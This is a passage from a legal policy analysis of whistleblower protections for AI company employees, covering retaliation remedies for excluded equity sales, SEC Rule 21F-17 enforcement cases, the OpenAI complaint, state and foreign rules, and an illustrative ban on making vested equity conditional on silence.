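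Under the second proposal, a court would presume that any forbidden action within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. California's SB 497 created such a presumption. The 90-day window works for dismissals, which often follow a report quickly, and would have worked for OpenAI's old exit terms, which could cancel units 60 days after someone left. It works poorly for tender offers, because if a company holds one sale a year and employees report at random times, only about a quarter of reports will fall within the 90 days before a sale. For equity, the presumption should instead cover the first sale after the report, whenever it happens.

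The third proposal concerns injunctions, court orders that can protect an employee while her case is pending. Gitau and colleagues would copy a California rule under which a public official asks the court for the order after finding reasonable cause to believe that an employer broke the law. Ganz and Koch would let the employee ask for the order herself and would keep it in force during an appeal. Their version works much better for a tender offer, which may be open for only 20 business days. An official who starts investigating when the offer opens will probably not finish before it closes.

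If the Department of Labor finds reasonable cause, the procedure that the bill borrows lets it order the company to reinstate an employee before the case ends, and the company's objections do not suspend that order. But reinstatement does not help a former employee who wants to sell her units. For her, a judge could order her 2,000 units and the buyer's $600,000 into escrow until the case ends. If she lost, she would get her units back and the buyer would get the money back, so a mistaken order would do the company little harm.

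The last change would let the Department of Labor fine an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and an individual up to $10,000. A company with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $200 million, about 74 times the larger back-pay award in the example. This would deter a rich company far more than an employee's damages could. It would work less well against a young laboratory with a high valuation and few customers. If the laboratory's revenue were $5 million, the maximum fine would be $50,000, even if it had cancelled units worth $3 million. The law could instead set the maximum at the higher of 1% of revenue and three times the value of the equity affected.

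The fine would also go to the government. Ganz and Koch say that penalties should ideally go to the person harmed, which would give an employee with unsellable equity some cash.

In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues proposed a simpler addition, a single sentence in the bill making equity clawbacks an express form of unlawful retaliation. They argue that a court might otherwise decide that the bill does not cover clawbacks, or treat the value of private equity as too speculative. The sentence would remove much of the doubt about cancellation. But a company can exclude someone from every sale without clawing anything back, so "clawback" is too narrow a word. The sentence could instead read as follows (an illustration, not proposed text):

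> Discrimination includes cancelling or redeeming a covered individual's vested equity, refusing consent to its transfer, and giving her worse access to a sale or donation round than other holders.

### Ordering a sale or a purchase

Even if a law names exclusion from a tender offer as retaliation, a court must still decide on the remedy. Suppose the holder proves, 18 months after the tender offer at $300 a unit, that the company excluded her because of her report. She still has her 2,000 units, so if the price has not changed, ordinary damages may again be only interest, which comes to $72,000 at 8% a year.

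The phrase "any other appropriate remedy" in the U.S. Senate bill seems broad enough to let a court award the employee the cash itself.

A court could order the company to include her in its next sale and let her sell more units than usual. If each holder may again sell 2,000 units, she could sell 4,000 to make up for the 2,000 she missed. This would cost the company almost nothing, since the buyer pays. The order would have to protect her units from a cutback. It would be useless if the company held no more sales, so the court could set a deadline of, say, six months.

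After that, the company would have to buy the 2,000 units at the last tender price. Using that price avoids most of the dispute between experts, because employees and a real buyer have already traded at it. At $300, she would receive $600,000 for the units, plus the $72,000 in interest. If a later tender offer had set the price at $200, she would receive only $400,000 for them, and the court could add $272,000 in damages so that she lost no money through the delay. If the price had risen to $400, she would receive $800,000 and would not need the interest. She would have a fair claim to that gain, though a company might call it a windfall, because she would have owned the units throughout and borne the risk that their price would fall.

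She might ask the court to make the company buy all 10,000 units for $3 million. This would leave her better off than if the company had never retaliated, because her colleagues could sell only 2,000 units each in the tender offer. Such an order is easier to justify if the company has excluded her more than once, since she would otherwise have to sue after every sale.

An order to buy her units also needs a fallback in case the company cannot lawfully comply. Delaware generally forbids a corporation to buy its own shares if doing so would impair its capital, which is more likely to affect a struggling start-up than a company that has just raised billions. In such cases, the court could let her sell the units to an outside buyer without the company's consent and make the company pay any difference between that buyer's price and the last tender price.

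Judges and officials might hesitate to order access to a share sale, or a purchase of the employee's shares at the last tender price, if the statute describes remedies only in general terms. Congress could remove the doubt by listing both alongside reinstatement and back pay.

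## Laws that forbid making pay conditional on silence

An anti-retaliation law helps someone who has spoken and can connect the company's punishment to what she said. It does little for people who read their contracts and keep quiet, because the company never has to punish them. To help them, a law has to act on the contract itself. Many laws do this by making a silencing term void, so courts will not enforce it. A ban on conditioning goes further and punishes a company for offering, imposing or maintaining a term that ties pay to silence, even if it never invokes the term.

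### Why the difference matters before anyone speaks

The hypothetical former employee, whose 10,000 vested units are worth $3 million, has promised not to disparage the company or forfeit her units, and a journalist asks her for an interview. If the law only makes the promise void, she still has to find out that the law exists, work out whether it covers what she wants to say, and be ready to defend that view in arbitration. If her lawyer puts the chance of losing at 10%, the unpaid interview has an expected cost of $300,000 before legal fees.

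A company risks very little by including a void term in its contracts. If an employee challenges the term and wins, the company is roughly where it would have been without it, and everyone who did not challenge it has kept quiet. A ban with a penalty of $50,000 per signed contract would give the company's lawyers a reason to delete the term before any employee saw it. Two hundred contracts would cost the company $10 million, even if every signatory ignored the term. A regulator could also prove the violation from the contract alone, without finding anyone who had been silenced.

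A law should void the promise of silence as well as fine the employer for demanding it, since a fine alone may leave the promise in force. Section 206.5 of California's Labor Code already combines voiding with a penalty for releases of wage claims. If an employer demands a release before paying wages due, the release is void and the demand is a misdemeanour. But the section concerns legal claims, not criticism, and may not cover AI employees' equity.

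### SEC Rule 21F-17

The SEC has had a partial ban since 2011. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to "take any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. The forbidden actions include enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such communications.

The case most like OpenAI's is the SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023). D. E. Shaw, a hedge fund manager, required about 400 departing employees to sign releases before it paid them deferred compensation and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars. By signing, employees stated that they had made no complaint about the firm to any government agency. Some who resigned had agreements that required them, if they did not sign, to return deferred pay they had already received and cover the firm's legal costs of recovering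 it.

In 2017 D. E. Shaw emailed all its staff that none of its agreements stopped them from going to regulators, but it did not correct its employment contracts until 2019 or its release until 2023. The SEC found that the uncorrected documents broke the rule despite the email, and the firm paid $10 million. OpenAI's memo of May 2024 and Google's assurance to its British staff resemble that email, because each company made a general statement while leaving signed contracts as they were. Such a statement may not be enough to comply with a rule of this kind.

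The rule also protects people who are not employees. The SEC (2024) fined J.P. Morgan Securities $18 million over releases that at least 362 retail clients had signed to receive credits or settlements of about $1,000 to $165,000. The releases let clients answer the SEC's questions but barred them from contacting it on their own. An exception that covers only answers to official inquiries is therefore too narrow, because the agency may never learn that there is anything to ask about.

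Private companies must comply too. Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska, had only 236 employees, according to JD Supra's *Implications of Two Recent SEC Enforcement Actions*. The SEC (2023) fined it $225,000 because its separation agreements let departing employees report to agencies but made them give up any reward for doing so. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a large case, and it treated the loss of that incentive as an impediment to reporting.

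Foot Locker, the shoe retailer, used a similar waiver in severance agreements with about 148 people. In *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), the SEC found a violation even though it acknowledged that it did not know of the company ever enforcing the waiver or of anyone staying silent because of it. OpenAI's main defence in 2024, that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, would fail under the same approach.

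Foot Locker's penalty was only $148,000, or about $1,000 per agreement, compared with about $25,000 per release for D. E. Shaw and almost $50,000 for J.P. Morgan. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) notes that many earlier companies paid much more. But Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) notes that this was the first such case under the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins, and interprets it as a sign that enforcement will continue. A fine of about $1,000 per agreement would be negligible for a rich AI company.

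The rule covers only communications with the SEC about securities law, so it would cover a researcher's report to the SEC that her company had misled investors about safety, but not a public warning about a dangerous model. Only the SEC enforces it. All four companies settled, so no court tested the agency's broad reading of "impede".

### The complaint about OpenAI

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. The complaint became public the next month, when The Washington Post obtained a related letter to the SEC's chairman. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the complainants' lawyers, lists four alleged violations:

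- The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Employees had to give up rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The exit release that Vox published best supports the last allegation, because it took away such rewards, much as Monolith's agreements did. But the release allowed reports to government agencies, which weakens the first two allegations against it. Those two allegations may concern other documents, since the lawyers refer to OpenAI's employment agreements.

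The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, require the company to tell past and current staff about their rights, and fine it for each improper agreement. The SEC would not say whether it had received anything, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). One of the complainants' lawyers said the agency had responded, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*).

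On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. That doesn't show that OpenAI complied with the rule, because the SEC can close an investigation without telling the public.

### State, British and European rules

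California's SB 53, which was written for AI companies, forbids developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations from making or enforcing contracts that prevent certain employees from reporting certain dangers. It covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and probably most engineers. Their reports must concern a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.

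SB 53 forbids making the contract as well as enforcing it, so it partly bans making pay conditional on silence. But it refers to an "employee", so a company could dispute whether it protects former employees. Its penalties of up to $1 million apply to breaches of its transparency duties, such as failing to publish a safety framework, but not to silencing contracts.

An older California rule, section 12964.5 of the Government Code, applies to all employers. A separation agreement may not stop an employee from telling a journalist or anyone else about harassment, discrimination or any other workplace conduct that she reasonably believes is illegal. An employer also may not require such a term in exchange for a raise or bonus, or as a condition of employment. The employer must tell a departing employee that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. The seven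 days in OpenAI's release normally contain exactly five business days. The section exempts a negotiated settlement of a discrimination or harassment claim that the employee has already filed.

Washington State's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, comes closer to a full ban on making pay conditional on silence. Employers may not even ask an employee to sign a forbidden silence term. An employer who does so owes her at least $10,000, plus her legal fees, whether or not she can prove a loss. The Act protects speech about discrimination, harassment, retaliation, wage violations, sexual assault and conduct that violates "a clear mandate of public policy". A researcher could argue that releasing a dangerous model fits the last category, but this looks untested.

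In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes a term void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure can be about a danger to health or safety, even if no law is broken. The Act sometimes protects disclosures to the press, for instance if the worker has already raised the matter with her employer, acts reasonably and doesn't speak for personal gain. But section 43J imposes no penalty, so Google DeepMind could leave its lifetime clause in British contracts without legal consequences. The body that regulates solicitors in England and Wales has partly filled this gap by warning that it may discipline lawyers who draft improper non-disclosure agreements.

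Article 24 of the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive prevents any agreement or condition of employment from waiving the rights the directive gives. Article 23 requires member states to penalise anyone who hinders or tries to hinder a report. Each state sets its own penalties, so the deterrent varies. The directive covers former workers and shareholders, so a former employee who still holds shares could qualify on either ground. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects public disclosures if official channels have failed, if using them has little prospect of success or risks retaliation, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public.

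American labour law briefly seemed to offer broader protection. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a Michigan hospital had offered 11 employees it was dismissing severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The National Labor Relations Board ruled that merely offering these agreements was illegal, because the terms could deter employees from using their right to act together over working conditions. A federal appeals court enforced the order against the hospital in 2024 but did not endorse the Board's wider change in the law. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance based on a broad reading of the ruling. The Board does not appear to have overruled *McLaren Macomb*, but members who disagree with it could.

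Even if the ruling lasts, it would only partly help AI researchers. Federal labour law excludes supervisors and managers, and it mainly protects speech connected with working conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the broadcaster Jefferson Standard dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. A researcher who criticises a product's safety but not her working conditions would have a similar problem.

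### Public criticism remains largely unprotected

Most of these rules protect reports to officials, but a non-disparagement clause mainly affects what people tell journalists, write in essays or say at conferences.

| Rule | Reports to officials | Public statements about illegal conduct | Public criticism of lawful conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | To the SEC, about securities law | No | No |
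| SB 53 | By staff who work on safety risks | No | No |
| California's rule on separation agreements | Yes | Yes, about the workplace | No |
| Washington's Silenced No More Act | Yes | Yes, about listed kinds of conduct | Perhaps, under "public policy" |
| UK section 43J | Yes | On strict conditions | Some dangers, on strict conditions |
| EU directive | In listed areas of EU law | On strict conditions | Rarely |
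| *McLaren Macomb* | About working conditions | About working conditions | About working conditions |

The last column covers an engineer who writes that a company's published safety report omits an obvious test. Her article may reveal no secret and accuse nobody of breaking the law. A careful company could exempt every official report from its non-disparagement clause, comply in most cases with all the American rules in the table, and still stop her from publishing.

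The federal Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard-form contracts that forbid or penalise customers' reviews, and it makes offering such a contract illegal. The Federal Trade Commission and the states enforce it. The Act expressly excludes employment contracts, so it doesn't stop an AI company from trying to bar its engineers by contract from publicly calling its chatbot dangerous.

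### Do void terms still deter people?

Gitau and colleagues argue that a term no court would enforce may still keep people silent because they are unsure of their rights or fear a dispute, citing *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others*, a March 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office. More direct evidence comes from research on non-compete clauses, which resemble non-disparagement clauses because both are meant to control what people do after leaving and some states refuse to enforce them.

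Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, used a survey of about 11,500 American workers and found that those with non-competes were less likely to move to a competitor, even in states that do not enforce the clauses. They looked for jobs and received offers about as often as other workers, but many who had an offer from a competitor cited the non-compete as a reason to decline it. Workers who thought a lawsuit or enforcement was likely were more likely to give this reason.

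Since the survey was not an experiment, employers that use non-competes may differ from others in ways that also keep staff in place. Prescott and Starr later tested the role of beliefs more directly in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*. Workers with unenforceable clauses tended to think them enforceable. Telling people what the law was changed their beliefs and plans, but the clause still influenced whether some would take a new job. Better information, such as a notice of rights in an exit package, therefore seems useful but insufficient.

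Research on state limits on NDAs is more directly about speech. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Starr studied laws in California, Illinois and New Jersey that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct. They compared employer reviews on Glassdoor before and after the laws, using other states as a control. Reviews became more negative where the laws applied, and more of them mentioned harassment. This suggests that the NDAs had been suppressing information, although anonymous reviewers risk much less than a named critic with $3 million in equity.

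None of this research covers AI researchers. They can afford better lawyers than most workers, which should make them harder to bluff, but they also have more to lose if the lawyer is wrong. The SEC's cases contain a little evidence about well-paid staff. In the D. E. Shaw case, the SEC knew of one former employee whom the firm's agreements had initially discouraged from contacting the agency. That count would omit anyone who never came forward, so one person out of 400 may understate the effect.

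### The AIWI and CARMA clause

In July 2026 AIWI and CARMA also proposed adding a clause modelled on Rule 21F-17 to the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Under the draft by Gitau and colleagues, no employer could "impede, interfere with, restrict, or discourage" someone from activity the Act protects. The ban would cover imposing, maintaining, enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement that a person could reasonably understand as restricting that activity.

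The word "maintaining" extends the clause to old contracts that a company has stopped using but never withdrawn. The clause also depends on how an employee could reasonably read the agreement, so a company could not defend frightening language by arguing that no court would enforce it.

The clause protects only the activity that the Act protects. It would not protect an interview or an essay unless Congress also accepts the separate AIWI and CARMA amendment on public disclosures. That amendment sets conditions for protection, such as an earlier report through official channels that led to no adequate action, so it would not cover most ordinary criticism. The methods listed in the clause are all agreements, and a company might argue that a rule about who may sell shares is not an agreement. It is also unclear what a company would pay for a violation, because the fine that AIWI and CARMA propose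 attaches to the Act's ban on retaliation, and the draft does not place the new clause within that ban.

### An illustrative ban

A law aimed at vested equity could be shorter than most of these rules and cover more speech. The text below is an illustration and does not come from a bill or published proposal. In it, "worker" includes former employees and contractors, and "earned equity" means equity for which the worker has completed the required service.

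> 1. A company may not offer, impose or maintain any term or practice that makes a worker's earned equity depend on her not criticising the company, or on her promising not to.
> 2. This applies to whether she keeps the equity, whether and at what price the company redeems it, and whether, when and how much of it she may sell, transfer or donate.
> 3. A term that breaks this law is void. For each worker subject to it, the company must also pay a penalty of 5% of the value of her earned equity, or $10,000 if that is more, even if nobody stayed silent or lost anything.
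> 4. A company may protect information that it keeps secret, but may not treat information as confidential merely because disclosing it would harm the company.
> 5. When a company settles a claim that a worker has filed over earned equity, it may pay her for silence only with a separate sum that she can refuse without losing the rest of the settlement.
> 6. Before any sale of workers' equity that it arranges or approves, a company must give every holder its written criteria. It may not reserve discretion to exclude or limit a particular holder.
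> 7. The attorney general or an affected worker may enforce this law. No contract can waive it.

The penalty depends on the equity at stake because a flat fine that would deter a start-up may be trivial for a company worth a trillion dollars. If 500 former employees each held $3 million of earned equity under a forbidden term, the company would pay $75 million. At Foot Locker's rate, it would pay $500,000. NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC’s Enforcement* similarly argues for counting each silencing contract as a separate violation, with a fine of $510,962 or $1,116,140 each. At the lower figure, D. E. Shaw would have paid about $204 million for its 400 releases.

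A large penalty that took effect immediately would be unfair to a company that had inherited old contracts. The law could give companies 60 days to release every affected person in writing and exempt those that did from the penalty. This would also inform former employees, who may not follow changes in employment law.

### Freedom of contract

The ban would remove an option that some employees might prefer. A person who never plans to criticise the company would give up nothing she values by accepting a silence term, and could in theory get more equity in return. But companies probably don't pay extra for such terms. OpenAI put its term into exit papers, long after employees had agreed on their pay, and offered no new money for it.

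The ban still lets a company buy silence with money it does not already owe, such as severance. Legislators who find this too lenient could extend paragraph 1 to severance, but some departing staff would then receive less, because a company would pay less without the promise. A ban limited to earned equity is easier to defend because it stops a company from using pay for past work to buy a new promise.

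Companies could also object to a state law that changed contracts they had already signed. The US Constitution limits states' power to impair existing contracts, but courts generally allow a law that serves a significant public purpose by reasonable means. A legislature could reduce the risk by recording its evidence of harm, giving companies time to comply and leaving the rest of their contracts unchanged. A federal law would avoid this restriction, which applies only to states.

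### Paid settlements

Severance is easy to separate from earned equity, but a dispute over the equity itself is harder to handle. Suppose the company says the holder never completed her service, she says she did, and they want to settle. If the law banned any silence term in the settlement, the company would probably offer less and more cases would go to a hearing. If the law exempted all settlements, a company could dispute every critic's equity and then settle in exchange for silence.

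Under paragraph 5, the company might offer $2 million for her claim and $300,000 for her silence. She could take only the $2 million and still give the interview. A determined company could instead offer $300,000 for the claim and $2 million for her silence. She could refuse both and continue her case, but that is a poor option if she needs cash. An arbitrator or judge could check the split before the settlement took effect, though this would cause some delay.

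For more than 50 years, even the SEC barred people who settled with it from denying its allegations. It dropped the policy in May 2026, and Morrison Foerster quotes the SEC's concern that the policy may have suggested the agency was "trying to shield itself from criticism". A company that kept a similar term could fairly argue that a settlement ends a dispute only if the other side stops arguing it in public. This argument is strongest for statements about the details of the dispute and much weaker for statements about the safety of the company's products.

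### Trade secrets

The ban need not expose any secrets, since it protects criticism and leaves existing duties of confidentiality in place. But a company could rewrite its confidentiality agreement to forbid the same criticism as a non-disparagement clause. D. E. Shaw's employment agreements defined confidential information to include anything an employee learned at work that could reasonably be expected to be "deleterious" to the firm if disclosed. Because that definition is based on harm, it covers embarrassing facts as well as valuable ones.

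Paragraph 4 rules out that definition, but disputes over mixed statements would remain. If the holder says she does not trust the company's testing, and the company claims she revealed an unpublished test result, someone has to decide whether she did. The ban would work better with a narrow misconduct clause that lets the company recover only a loss it proves before an arbitrator.

### Federal preemption

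Congress could preempt a state ban, as the federal AI package now under discussion would do to some state AI laws. A state could reduce that risk by applying its ban to every private company that pays staff in equity, instead of only to AI developers, because a general employment law is less likely to count as an AI law. Whether the ban survived would depend on the final wording of any federal act.

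Federal law creates smaller problems. States generally cannot regulate conduct that federal labour law arguably protects or prohibits, so a company might argue that only the National Labor Relations Board can regulate silence terms in severance agreements. Terms that tie equity to not criticising a product publicly are further from the board's work. Federal arbitration law could send a worker's own claim to a private arbitrator even if the state objected. But an attorney general who has not signed an arbitration agreement can still sue, as the Supreme Court held for a federal agency in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002). That is a good reason to let public officials help enforce the ban.

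A Delaware corporation might also argue that redeeming shares is an internal corporate matter for Delaware law. That objection has some force against a state trying to rewrite the terms of stock, but less against a penalty for pressuring people who work in California. It would not apply if Delaware or Congress passed the ban.

### Neutral-looking sale criteria

The company could comply with the text by never mentioning speech. It might exclude anyone who left before a certain date, works for a nonprofit or has "interests that conflict with the company's". Each rule could have an ordinary purpose but also exclude a known critic. Paragraph 6 forbids the third rule if the company decides case by case what counts as a conflict, but not the first two.

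A regulator could check whether a rule excludes more critics than chance would explain. Suppose a new rule excludes 20 of 100 former employees, and 10 of the 100 have criticised the company in public. If the rule were unrelated to criticism, it would exclude about two of the critics. If it excludes seven or more, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a random selection of 20 people would include that many critics only about once in 2,500 times. The company should then have to explain the rule. The explanation may be innocent, since people who joined safety nonprofits are more likely to criticise AI companies and also more likely to have left in the same year.

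Statistics help much less when there is only one critic. If a rule excludes a fifth of former employees, she had a 20% chance of being excluded even if the company wasn't targeting her. The regulator would need other evidence, such as emails, suspicious timing or a weak business reason for the rule. The law could require the company to keep records for six years of how it chose the criteria, and to treat anyone who qualified for an earlier sale as still eligible. Even then, a company could choose a plausible rule, long before anyone had spoken, that favours current staff over the people most likely to become critics.
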